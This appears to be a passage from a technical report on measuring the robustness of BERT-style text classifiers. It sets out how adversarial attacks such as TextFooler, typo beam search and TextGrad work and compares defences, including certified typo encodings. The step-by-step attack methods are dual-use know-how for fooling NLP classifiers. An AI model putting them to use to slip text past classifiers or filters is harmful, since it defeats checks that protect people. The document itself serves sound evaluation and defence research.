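| Dyrmishi and colleagues | BAE, reviews | 55.4% | 88.8% |
| *TF-Attack* | Its own attack, IMDB | 87% | 93% |
| *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* | Its own attack, financial sentences | 59% | not reported |

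Readers' accuracy on altered sentences depends heavily on the attack. With TextFooler, it is not significantly different from their accuracy on unaltered text. With BAE, which replaces words with BERT's predictions, it is close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT's predictions fit the context but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, "terrible" fits most contexts where "wonderful" does.

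PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense, but it doesn't check which sense a word has in the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used software to sort 26,600 of its swaps in news articles. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Attacks often try to filter out bad swaps by using a neural network to score how similar the new sentence is to the old one and requiring a high score. Chiang and Lee found that these scores were about as high for antonyms as for synonyms.

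An attack searches for versions of a sentence that change the model's answer, and changing the correct label is an easy way to do that. Before it was trained to fool the classifier, the paraphrasing program kept the label in every case that the judges checked, but it fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often as it did after training. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, had online workers judge the sentiment of sentences produced by three attacks, with the option of answering that they couldn't tell, and concluded that all three attacks sacrificed the original sentiment to some extent in order to succeed. So even if label-changing versions are rare in B(x), they may be common among the versions that an attack returns.

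More recent work sometimes uses a language model as the judge. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether five attacks had preserved the meaning of film reviews, and its scores ranged from 61% to 66%. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the changes may have fooled GPT-4o as well, so a low score does not show that a person would read the text differently.

There is much less human evidence about typos. Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them. It is therefore fair to expect most typos to preserve the label, but a spelling checker won't flag a typo that is itself a real word, such as "worm" or "griping".

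### Sets that are too large or too small

If B(x) contains versions with a different right answer, attack accuracy and robust accuracy will both be too low. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 sentences right and an attack causes errors on 80 of those 90, for an attack accuracy of 10%. Readers then find that 20 of the 80 altered sentences have a different label. If those 20 no longer count as errors, attack accuracy rises to 30%. That figure may be too high, because the attack stopped at the first version that caused an error and might have found one that kept the original label if it had kept searching.

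Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler with stricter limits on its changes. They kept its search method, required much greater similarity between words and between sentences, and added a grammar checker. Human ratings for meaning rose to about 4 on all three review datasets; people did not rate the MNLI results. The attack's success rate, the share of the model's correct answers it turned wrong, fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences and from 95.1% to 14.8% for BERT on MNLI. When the researchers dropped only the stricter word-similarity rule, the success rate on MNLI rose back to 82.7%.

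Hauser and colleagues point out that the strict limits behind the 85% figure also exclude many swaps that their workers had accepted. Leaving out harmless changes makes a model look more robust than it is, because the model is never tested on them. BERT's real robustness to acceptable word swaps probably lies between the two results, which are very far apart.

A perturbation set can include changes that alter a sentence's meaning and still leave out common typos. The typo rule allows "griping" for "gripping", but it excludes "teh" for "the", because that changes the last letter, and it excludes any word with two mistakes. Allowing too many changes lowers robust accuracy and allowing too few raises it, and there is no general way to know which effect is larger.

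### Why researchers use imperfect sets

The ideal set would contain every version of a sentence that a careful reader would give the same label as the original. No program can list that set or reliably test whether a sentence belongs to it. The typo rule and Jia and colleagues' fixed word lists are cruder, but they define exactly which sentences are allowed. Researchers can therefore compute the size of the set, check every member or prove something about all of them. Letting each word vary independently makes this easier, and some proof methods, such as the interval bounds that Jia and colleagues used, rely on it.

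A fixed perturbation set also allows fair comparisons between search methods. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because its rules were looser, not because its search was better. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules on the same film reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%.

For someone who wants a guarantee, a set that is too small is a more serious fault than one that is too large. If a model gives the original label to every version in B(x), it also does so for every acceptable version in B(x), so robust accuracy on an overly large set is a lower bound on robust accuracy over its acceptable part. A set that is too small gives no such bound, because a model that withstands every change in it may still fail on an omitted typo, such as "teh" for "the". Jones and colleagues therefore regard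 the size of their set as a strength. Their best system scored 80.7% on SST-2 with typos allowed in every word, while an earlier defence based on spelling correction had scored 75.0% against a single typo.

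## Attack accuracy: searching for a change that breaks the model

A sentence counts as wrong if the model misclassifies even one version of it, and a search through a hundred well-chosen versions often finds one. When Jones and colleagues searched for typos that would make BERT misclassify SST-2's film reviews, its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 8.7%. So BERT classifies at most 8.7% of the reviews correctly under every typo they permitted.

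### A beam search for typos

Their attack is a beam search with a width of five. It goes through the sentence one word at a time and keeps the five most damaging versions found so far. For "the movie was miserable" it works roughly like this:

1. Try a few typos in "the" and run the model on each resulting sentence.
2. Rank the results, normally by the model's confidence in the correct label, and keep the five with the lowest confidence.
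3. Try a few typos in "movie" in each of those five sentences, rank all the results, and again keep five.
4. Do the same for "was" and "miserable". The attack succeeds if the model gives any version a wrong label.

The search keeps five versions because typos can cause an error in combination. A greedy search, which keeps only the best version at each step, would discard a typo in "movie" that does little harm alone but changes the model's answer when combined with a later typo in "miserable".

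The search tries very few typos per word. According to the paper's appendix, it tries four random typos in a word of fewer than five letters and only deletions in a longer word, so it tries 7 of the 389 possible typos in "miserable". The main text gives a slightly different rule, allowing at most as many typos as the word has letters. Under either rule, the attack could build at most 1,000 of the sentence's 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the beam search tests fewer than 100 of them.

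BERT still fails on most reviews under this weak attack. A better attack could only lower a model's accuracy, so low accuracy here is strong evidence that the model is fragile. High accuracy would be weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might still break the model.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, the word-replacement attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first works out which words matter most to the model. It deletes each word in turn and measures how the model's confidence changes. Write F_y(x) for the model's confidence in the correct label y, and x∖w for the sentence without the word w. If the model still gives the correct label after the deletion, the importance of w is

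$$I(w)=F_y(x)-F_y(x\setminus w)$$

If the deletion changes the model's answer to another label ȳ, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in that label:

$$I(w)=\big[F_y(x)-F_y(x\setminus w)\big]+\big[F_{\bar y}(x\setminus w)-F_{\bar y}(x)\big]$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that "the movie was miserable" is negative. Without "movie" it is 93% confident, so the importance of "movie" is 0.02. Without "miserable" it is 40% confident in negative and 60% confident in positive, so the importance of "miserable" is the 0.55 drop in negative plus the 0.55 rise in positive, or 1.10. The attack starts with "miserable". It never replaces very common words such as "the".

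For each word, in order of importance, TextFooler then does the following:

1. Collect up to 50 words with similar word vectors (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).
2. Remove those with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate neural network.
3. Run the model on the sentence with each remaining replacement.
4. If any replacement changes the label, return the one that best preserves the meaning, and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the model's confidence the most and move on to the next word.

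If the words run out before the label changes, the attack has failed and the model keeps its point for that example.

In 2019, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on samples of 1,000 MNLI examples from 85.1% to 9.6% on the kinds of text it was trained on, and from 82.1% to 8.3% on other kinds. It needed about 80 queries to the model per example and changed about 15% of the words. These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because TextFooler used a loose definition of a synonym.

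The importance ranking causes most of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers picked words at random instead, changing the same share of words by the same rules, BERT's accuracy under attack was 59.2% instead of 4.0% on SNLI, and 68.3% instead of 11.5% on film reviews. The same model's attack accuracy therefore differed by more than 50 points depending on how the attack chose which words to replace.

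### Labels, scores and gradients

TextFooler and the usual form of beam search need the model's confidence scores but not access to its internals. Other attacks need more information or less.

An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used gradients to rank words by importance. This takes one forward and one backward pass for all the words, whereas ranking by deletion takes one run of the model per word. Using the gradient ranking in TextFooler cut the time to attack 1,000 long film reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

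Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, used gradients to guide the whole search. A language model first suggests replacements for each position in the sentence. The attack must then decide which positions to change and which replacements to use. These are yes-or-no choices, and gradients only work on quantities that vary smoothly, so TextGrad gives each choice a probability. It samples 20 altered sentences from these probabilities, averages the gradients, and adjusts the probabilities to make an error more likely. It then repeats the process from the new probabilities. The quantity it tries to reduce is

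$$\max\{Z_{\text{original}}-\max_{\text{other}}Z_{\text{other}},\;0\}$$

where each Z is a logit, the raw score that the model gives a label before converting it to a confidence. This reaches zero when the original label no longer has the highest score. A second term penalises unnatural text.

Attacks at the other extreme have access only to the model's labels. Many of these begin with a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, then undo as many changes as they can while keeping the answer wrong. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small group of words that largely determine the label, so that the label rarely changes when only the other words vary. It then replaces the words in that group with near-synonyms.

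| Attack | What it needs from the model | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | Labels | Words |
| Beam search of Jones and colleagues | Scores, in the usual form | Letters |
| TextFooler | Scores | Words |
| TextGrad | Gradients | Words or parts of words |

Someone estimating robust accuracy should use all the information available, even though a real attacker may see only the model's labels. Robust accuracy depends on which harmful versions of an input exist, regardless of who could find them.

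### What makes the bound loose

If a search finds no change to an example that makes the model err, such a change may still exist. Attack accuracy counts all these undecided examples as successes for the model.

A search can miss errors because its list of candidates is too short, as with the 7 typos for "miserable". Even a long list doesn't help much if the search tests few of the combinations. Yoo and Qi point out that a text of N words with M possible replacements each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For an 11-word sentence, the average length on MNLI, TextFooler's 50 candidates per word give about 6 × 10^18 versions before filtering, and TextFooler tests about 80 of them.

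The limit on queries can greatly affect the accuracy an attack leaves. Liang and colleagues allowed every attack 100 queries per example. With that limit, TextHoaxer, an older label-only attack, had a 42.2% success rate against BERT on MNLI. This leaves an accuracy of between 43% and 49%, depending on whether the rate is a share of all examples or only of those BERT first got right. In the results that *RL-ATTACK* lists, TextHoaxer leaves BERT at 2.9% accuracy with 1,000 queries. The extra queries probably explain much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because TextHoaxer also changed more of the words (12.7%, compared with 7.2% at 100 queries) and the two BERT models may have differed.

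An attack also misses errors when it stops searching too soon. TextFooler goes through the words once and never revisits a replacement. PivotAttack first hides random words in five copies of the text and skips the example if the model's label seems too stable. Stopping at the first error, however, doesn't affect the bound, because one error is enough to show that the model isn't robust on that example.

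Jones and colleagues could measure the gap between attack accuracy and robust accuracy directly for their best defended system. Its accuracy was 73.4% under the beam search and 71.3% when they checked every permitted typo. The 2.1-point gap is reassuring, but that defence makes most typos look the same to the classifier, so a search has much less to miss. For ordinary BERT the gap cannot exceed 6.6 points, because its average attack accuracy is 6.6% and robust accuracy cannot be negative. BERT behind a spelling corrector had an attack accuracy of 35.3%, so its gap could be far larger, and the researchers thought its robust accuracy was probably much lower.

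### Stronger attacks on robustly trained models

Looseness can also come from an attack that is poorly matched to the defence. Hou and colleagues attacked several versions of BERT on SST-2, one with ordinary training and the others with training meant to resist attacks. PGD-AT, FreeLB, InfoBERT and ASCC make small changes during training to the numbers representing the words. For the last two models in the table, the researchers instead trained BERT on altered sentences produced with TextFooler and TextGrad.

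| Training | Unmodified | Under TextFooler | Under TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| PGD-AT | 92.3% | 23.7% | 10.2% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 26.2% | 7.3% |
| InfoBERT | 92.9% | 18.4% | 6.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| On TextFooler's sentences | 88.2% | 49.7% | 16.0% |
| On TextGrad's sentences | 80.4% | 33.9% | 50.6% |

Under TextFooler, FreeLB seems to add 10 points to BERT's robustness. Under TextGrad it adds about 1.

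TextGrad and TextFooler take their replacement words from different places, so some of the difference in their results could come from the words rather than the search. Hou and colleagues therefore also ran a greedy search on TextGrad's list of replacements. Against the ASCC model, the greedy search turned 80.5% of the correct answers into errors and TextGrad turned 92.0%, which left accuracies of about 17% and 7%. Since both used the same list, this difference comes from the search.

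The most misleading result came from GBDA, an older attack that also uses gradients. It broke only 27.7% of the ASCC model's correct answers, although it broke 85.7% of ordinary BERT's. An evaluator who ran only GBDA would have reported an accuracy of about 64% for the ASCC model, which TextGrad reduces to 7%.

Against six robustly trained models on RTE, TextFooler's success rates ranged from 49.4% to 68.4%, and TextGrad's from 67.5% to 87.0%. TextGrad had the highest rate of any attack on four of the models. GBDA beat it on the other two by less than 2 points each, which is a handful of sentences on a task as small as RTE.

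Attack accuracy depends on how much of the input the attack may change, as well as on the attack itself. When TextFooler could change only 5% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, it broke 14.6% of ordinary BERT's correct answers, leaving an accuracy of about 80%. With a limit of 30%, it broke 86.7% and left an accuracy of about 12%. Both results are valid, but the second measures robustness to a larger set of perturbations.

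### Confidence that misleads the search

An attack that relies on confidence scores can fail because the scores have stopped being informative. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose. A classifier turns its logits l into confidences with the formula

$$P(c)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Changing T never changes which label has the highest confidence, so the model's answers stay the same. But a very low T pushes the confidence in that label almost to 100%.

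Suppose a model outputs logits of 3 for negative and 0 for positive on a review. At T = 1, its confidence in negative is 95.3%. If deleting a word lowers the first logit to 1, the confidence falls to 73.1%, and TextFooler uses this drop to rank the word as important. At T = 0.05, the confidence is above 99.9999% before and after the deletion, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both numbers to exactly 100%. The measured drop is then zero, so TextFooler can't distinguish this word from an unimportant one.

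Raina and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, using DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT. To undo the effect, they chose a new temperature that made the model's confidences realistic again on a separate set of labelled reviews. They ran the attack on a copy of the model rescaled with this temperature, then tested the altered reviews on the original model.

| Model | Unmodified | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler after rescaling |
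|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | not needed |
| Ordinary, with a very low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Trained with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| Trained with DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The first two models give the same label to every possible input, so their robust accuracy is identical. The apparent gain of 37 points is due entirely to the attack's failure. An attack that used only labels would have had the same result on both models.

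The last two models became overconfident by accident. DDi-AT, a published method for making models more robust, normalises the gradients during training, and the researchers traced the overconfidence to this step. Using the step alone, without training on attacks, also made a model look robust. The researchers recommend rescaling the outputs in every robustness evaluation, which is easy but requires access to the logits.

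### Attacks from 2026 and looser rules

Recent attacks can reduce BERT's accuracy to nearly zero. *RL-ATTACK* trains a small network to propose replacements, and rewards it when they lower the target model's confidence in the correct label. On MNLI, BERT scored 3.0% under the attack before the network was trained and 0.9% after, with about 15 queries per example. The rules for changing the text were the same both times, so the further drop came from adapting the attack to the model.

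The 0.9% shouldn't be compared with TextFooler's 9.6% in the same way. *RL-ATTACK* can replace a token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) with any of the 30,522 in BERT's vocabulary. In one of its examples, it replaces a full stop with the letter "g", so that a sentence ends in "peopleg", and TextFooler's rules exclude this change.

A genetic search makes a population of altered texts, then repeatedly selects and recombines the most damaging ones. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that such a search cut one model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while two other attacks left it at 27.6% and 44.3%. But the genetic search also changed nearly twice as many words as the other two, which may explain some of its advantage.

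Liang and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison on a GLUE task. They ran eight label-only attacks on the same BERT model, using SST-2 sentences and a limit of 100 queries. The success rates ranged from 17.8% to 30.6%, so an evaluator would have reported an attack accuracy between about 68% and 81%, depending on the attack. PivotAttack, the strongest of the eight, had almost the same success rate (29.6%) against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

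An attack can also succeed by making changes outside the perturbation set. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a 100% success rate against two typo defences, including the one by Jones and colleagues, once typos could fall anywhere in a word. The paper concludes that such defences give a false sense of robustness. That is a fair warning about real attackers, but it doesn't contradict the 71.3% figure, which applies only to typos that leave the first and last letters unchanged.

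### Combining several attacks

Since different attacks miss different errors, an evaluator can run several and count an example as right only if the model withstands them all. For attacks a₁ to a_K, the combined accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{comb}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{k}\mathbf{1}[f(a_k(x))=y]$$

When several attacks are combined, an example counts as correct only if the model answers correctly under all of them. The resulting accuracy can never be higher than the accuracy under any one of the attacks. It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that every attack stays within the same perturbation set.

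In the ten-sentence example at the start of this report, the model got nine right and the search broke three. A second search might break only two, sentences 5 and 9.

| Sentences | After search 1 | After search 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7, 8 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
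| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 50% |

The second search is weaker, but adding it lowers the bound from 60% to 50%. The true robust accuracy is 40%, still lower than the bound because both searches miss the error in sentence 6.

The two accuracies alone don't determine the combined accuracy. It would have stayed at 60% if the second search had broken two of the sentences that the first one broke, but fallen to 40% if it had broken two others. Papers therefore need to publish the outcome for each example as well as the totals.

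Averaging accuracy across attacks gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than using the strongest attack alone. Hou and colleagues report an average of 32.2% over four attacks and a fixed test set for the model trained on TextFooler's sentences. TextGrad alone reduced that model's accuracy to 16.0%, about half the average.

Repeating a single randomized attack works the same way. TextGrad restarts its search several times from different random points, and an evaluator could rerun the beam search with new random typos. Each extra run can lower the combined accuracy but never raise it.

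### The attack success rate

Many of these papers report the attack success rate rather than attack accuracy. The formula that links the two comes from counting examples. If the model gets R of N examples right and the attack turns S of those into errors, the success rate is S/R. As long as the other examples stay wrong, the model is right on R − S examples under attack, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}=\frac{R-S}{N}=\frac{R}{N}\left(1-\frac{S}{R}\right)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

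BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.8% to 8.7% under attack, so the attack's success rate was 1 − 8.7/93.8 = 90.7%. BERT originally classified about 1,708 of the 1,821 reviews correctly, and the attack made it misclassify about 1,550 of those.

Definitions of the success rate are often vague about which examples the denominator includes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* describes it as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples, which could include sentences the model misclassified before the attack. The published results show that these sentences are excluded. One older model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, with a reported success rate of 95.8%. This matches (84.3 − 3.5)/84.3, whereas counting every wrong answer would give 96.5%.

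The attack success rate can make a model that does badly on unmodified text look better than it is, because the rate excludes examples the model already got wrong before the attack. If one model is 95% accurate and loses half of its correct answers under attack, it still gets 47.5% right. A second model that is 60% accurate and loses 40% of its correct answers has a lower attack success rate, but gets only 36% right.

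This also happens with real systems. Under the beam search on SST-2, the accuracy of one of Jones and colleagues' defended systems fell from 80.6% to 80.3%, and that of another fell from 83.1% to 82.1%. The second system classifies more of the attacked reviews correctly, even though the attack's success rate against it is three times as high (1.2% compared with 0.4%). It is best to report standard accuracy and attack accuracy together, since readers can then work out the success rate.

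### Comparing two systems

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the system with the higher score is not necessarily more robust. Suppose system A scores 50% under an attack and system B scores 40%. If the attack found nearly all of B's errors but missed many of A's, the true robust accuracies could be 10% for A and 35% for B. This can happen even when both systems face the same attack, because an attack may work much better on one system than on another.

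The last two models in the table from Hou and colleagues show such a reversal. The model trained on TextFooler's sentences leads the other 49.7% to 33.9% under TextFooler but trails it 16.0% to 50.6% under TextGrad. Each model does best against the attack it saw in training. Yoo and Qi cite the general recommendation to test defences with other attacks.

Hou and colleagues also ran two other attacks, and the TextGrad-trained model scored higher on both, with 27.6% to 20.8% on BERT-Attack and 41.1% to 19.8% on BAE. This is decent evidence in its favour, but the test is not quite neutral, because both attacks get their replacement words from a language model, like TextGrad but unlike TextFooler.

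An attack accuracy can show that one system is less robust than another if the other's robust accuracy is known exactly or has a certified lower bound. BERT behind a spelling corrector averaged 35.3% under the beam search, so its robust accuracy is at most 35.3% on those test examples. The best defended system of Jones and colleagues has an exact robust accuracy of 71.3% on the same examples and typos, so a stronger attack could not reverse the order of the two systems.

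## Exact robust accuracy: checking every allowed change

Running BERT on every permitted version of a sentence would take far too long. Jones and colleagues avoid this by putting a fixed lookup table in front of BERT. The table replaces each word with one from a smaller set, usually giving a word and its typos the same replacement. BERT can then receive only a few inputs per sentence, however many typos are possible, so a program can test them all.

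### From typos to encodings

An encoding is the text that comes out of the table. The researchers build the system in five steps:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English, skipping any that a standard set of word vectors lacks.
2. Sort these words into groups, so that words that share a typo are often in the same group. "At" and "abet", for example, can both become "aet".
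3. Send each typo to the group of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Aet" goes to the group of "at".
4. Replace every word and typo with the most frequent word in its group. Anything that is neither a listed word nor a permitted typo of one becomes the placeholder that stood for hidden words in BERT's pre-training.
5. Fine-tune BERT on training sentences encoded in this way.

Write π for the table, g for the fine-tuned BERT and x₁, …, x_L for the words of a sentence. The whole system is then

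$$f(x)=g\big(\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\dots,\pi(x_L)\big)$$

The table maps each word separately. So if the first word and its permitted typos map to n₁ different outputs, the second word and its typos to n₂, and so on, BERT can receive exactly n₁ × n₂ × … × n_L different inputs.

For example, "the movie was fine" has 143,947,440 permitted versions. Suppose that every typo of "the" and "was" has the same output as the word itself. "Movie" can lose its "i" and become "move", and "fine" can become "fire" or "five". If these words are all in different groups and no other outputs are possible, the four words have 1, 2, 1 and 3 outputs, so BERT can receive only 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 inputs:

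| | fine | fire | five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **movie** | the movie was fine | the movie was fire | the movie was five |
| **move** | the move was fine | the move was fire | the move was five |

Finding the outputs takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 130 = 468 lookups in the table, one for each form of each word. Testing them takes six runs of BERT. If BERT labels all six inputs positive, the system is right on all 143,947,440 versions. If BERT gets "the move was fire" wrong, the sentence rightly counts as an error, because an attacker can produce that input with two typos.

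The spelling corrector that Jones and colleagues tested also turns typos back into words, but it uses the surrounding words to do so. A typo in one word can therefore change how it corrects another. A program can't work out the possible corrections for each word separately, so it would have to try every combination of typos to be sure of the result.

### Stability and fidelity

Choosing the groups is the hard part. If all 100,000 words were in one group, no typo in a listed word could change the encoding, but BERT would receive the same word over and over and could learn little except the sentence's length. If every word had its own group, BERT would receive nearly the original text, but many typos would turn one word into another.

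Jones and colleagues measure both effects. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w, with all the frequencies adding up to 1, and let n(w) be the number of different outputs that w and its typos can have. The stability of a grouping is

$$\mathrm{Stab}=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,n(w_i)$$

The highest possible value is −1, when each word has only one output.

Fidelity measures how well the encoding keeps different words apart. Give each word a vector v with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and give each group the average μ of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. Then

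$$\mathrm{Fid}=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{\text{group of }i}\rVert^2$$

Fidelity is 0, its highest value, when no words are merged. By the formula, merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q). Merging two words with a frequency of 0.4 each lowers it by 0.4, but merging a word with a frequency of 0.79 and one with 0.01 lowers it by only 0.02. Merging a rare word with a common one does little harm because BERT will learn to treat their shared encoding like the common word, which harms only the few sentences that contain the rare one.

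The simpler of the two groupings in the study, connected components, maximises stability and ignores fidelity. It links any two words that share a typo and puts all words joined by a chain of links into one group. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but they are in the same group because "abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and "aboet" with "about".

Agglomerative clustering avoids such chains when they cost too much. It starts with every word alone and repeatedly merges the pair of linked groups that most increases

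$$\Phi=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$$

The procedure stops when no merger would increase Φ. The paper says in places that it minimises Φ, but this must be a slip, since higher is better for both terms. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers used 0.3.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with frequencies of 0.60 for "at", 0.39 for "about" and 0.01 for "abet":

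| Groups | Stability | Fidelity | Φ at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −1.02 | 0 | −0.714 |
| "About" with "abet", "at" alone | −1.01 | −0.02 | −0.713 |
| All three together | −1.00 | −0.49 | −0.846 |

The middle grouping is best at γ = 0.3. Adding "at" to the group would make only the typos of "abet" more stable, but it would also make "at" and "about" indistinguishable. At γ = 0 only stability counts, so the connected component in the last row is best. At γ = 1 every word stays in its own group.

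Jones and colleagues tried different values of γ on SST-2. At γ = 0, standard and robust accuracy were almost equal. Raising γ increased standard accuracy because BERT could distinguish more words. It also widened the gap between the two accuracies because more typos changed the encoding. Robust accuracy therefore rose at first and then fell. It was highest on SST-2's development set at γ = 0.3, and the researchers used the resulting table for all six tasks.

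### Results on the six tasks

For the three systems without encodings, Jones and colleagues could measure only standard accuracy and accuracy under the beam search (all figures are percentages):

| Task | BERT, standard | BERT, attack | Trained with random typos, standard | Trained with random typos, attack | Typo corrector, standard | Typo corrector, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 92.2 | 17.1 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
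| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 84.3 | 1.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 88.7 | 27.6 | 87.6 | 52.0 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 83.0 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 87.4 | 10.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 63.5 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 21.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 83.1 | 12.2 | 78.2 | 35.3 |

For BERT with encodings, they could also compute the exact robust accuracy:

| Task | Connected components, standard | Connected components, attack | Connected components, robust | Agglomerative clusters, standard | Agglomerative clusters, attack | Agglomerative clusters, robust |
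|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 79.9 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 84.2 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 65.7 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 73.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

With agglomerative clusters, the system's standard accuracy is 10.1 points lower than ordinary BERT's, and its robust accuracy is at least 64.7 points higher. The drop in standard accuracy ranges from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. Agglomerative clusters beat connected components by 3.4 points in standard accuracy but only 1.3 in robust accuracy, and on QQP their robust accuracy is slightly lower.

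Many sentences have only one possible encoding, so no permitted typo changes BERT's input. With agglomerative clusters, this is true of 65.6% of the examples in SST-2 but only 25.2% in RTE. The drop from standard to robust accuracy is correspondingly smaller on SST-2, at 2.4 points, than on RTE, at 9.4. Most of the remaining examples have few encodings, and in both tasks most examples overall have fewer than nine.

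A few examples have more than 10,000 encodings. The researchers didn't test these and counted them as errors, so the robust accuracies are lower bounds. This affected 0.009% of the examples, or about six out of roughly 70,000. Even if all six were in the smallest task, RTE, and the system was right on them, the six-task average would rise by less than 0.4 points.

The encodings also explain why a limit on the number of altered words gives so little protection. In "the movie was fine", only two words have more than one output, so an attacker who may alter two words can already reach all six possible inputs. An attacker limited to one word can reach four. When Jones and colleagues repeated the exact check with such limits, allowing four altered words lowered accuracy on every task as far as having no limit did.

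### Shuffled letters, and typos outside the rules

For some perturbation sets, an encoding can stay the same under every allowed change. If an attacker may only reorder the inner letters of a word, the first letter, the last letter and an alphabetical list of the inner letters never change. A table built on these three things gives every shuffled version of a word the same encoding. Words such as "form" and "from" then become indistinguishable, but few words share an encoding with another word in this way.

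With this table, standard, attack and robust accuracy are equal on every task and average 81.4%. That is 4.8 points below ordinary BERT's standard accuracy, about half the drop caused by the defence against typos. The size of the drop depends on how many different words can be mistaken for one another after the permitted changes.

The guarantee ends at the edge of the perturbation set. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* retrained the agglomerative system on SST-2 and attacked it with up to ten edits per sentence, relaxing one rule at a time. The study reports success rates, from which the accuracies follow:

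| Rule that the attack could break | Success rate | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| Only one typo per word | 5.46% | 79.4% |
| Last letter stays fixed | 71.72% | 23.7% |
| First letter stays fixed | 88.93% | 9.3% |
| Only lowercase letters | 98.09% | 1.6% |

The table of encodings contains only permitted typos. If "fine" becomes "finr", the system may find no entry and pass BERT the placeholder, or it may find the entry for a different word. A larger table could include such typos, but more words would then share typos, and the groups would have to grow or become less stable.

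### Why the lead is at least 36 points

The agglomerative system has an exact robust accuracy of 71.3%, and the typo corrector's is at most 35.3%, so the agglomerative system leads by at least 36.0 points. On individual tasks, the minimum lead ranges from 27.5 points on SST-2 to 50.8 on MRPC.

The two attack accuracies differ by 38.1 points, but the agglomerative system's true lead over the corrector could be smaller or larger. The lead would shrink to 36.0 points if a better attack found all the agglomerative system's remaining errors and no new ones in the corrector, and it would grow if the attack found new errors mainly in the corrector.

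### The gap differs from system to system

We can't estimate the typo corrector's robust accuracy at about 33% by assuming it has the same 2.1-point gap between attack and robust accuracy as the agglomerative system. A few random typos per word will often reach most of the possible inputs when an encoded sentence has only six, but with the typo corrector they may reach only a tiny share.

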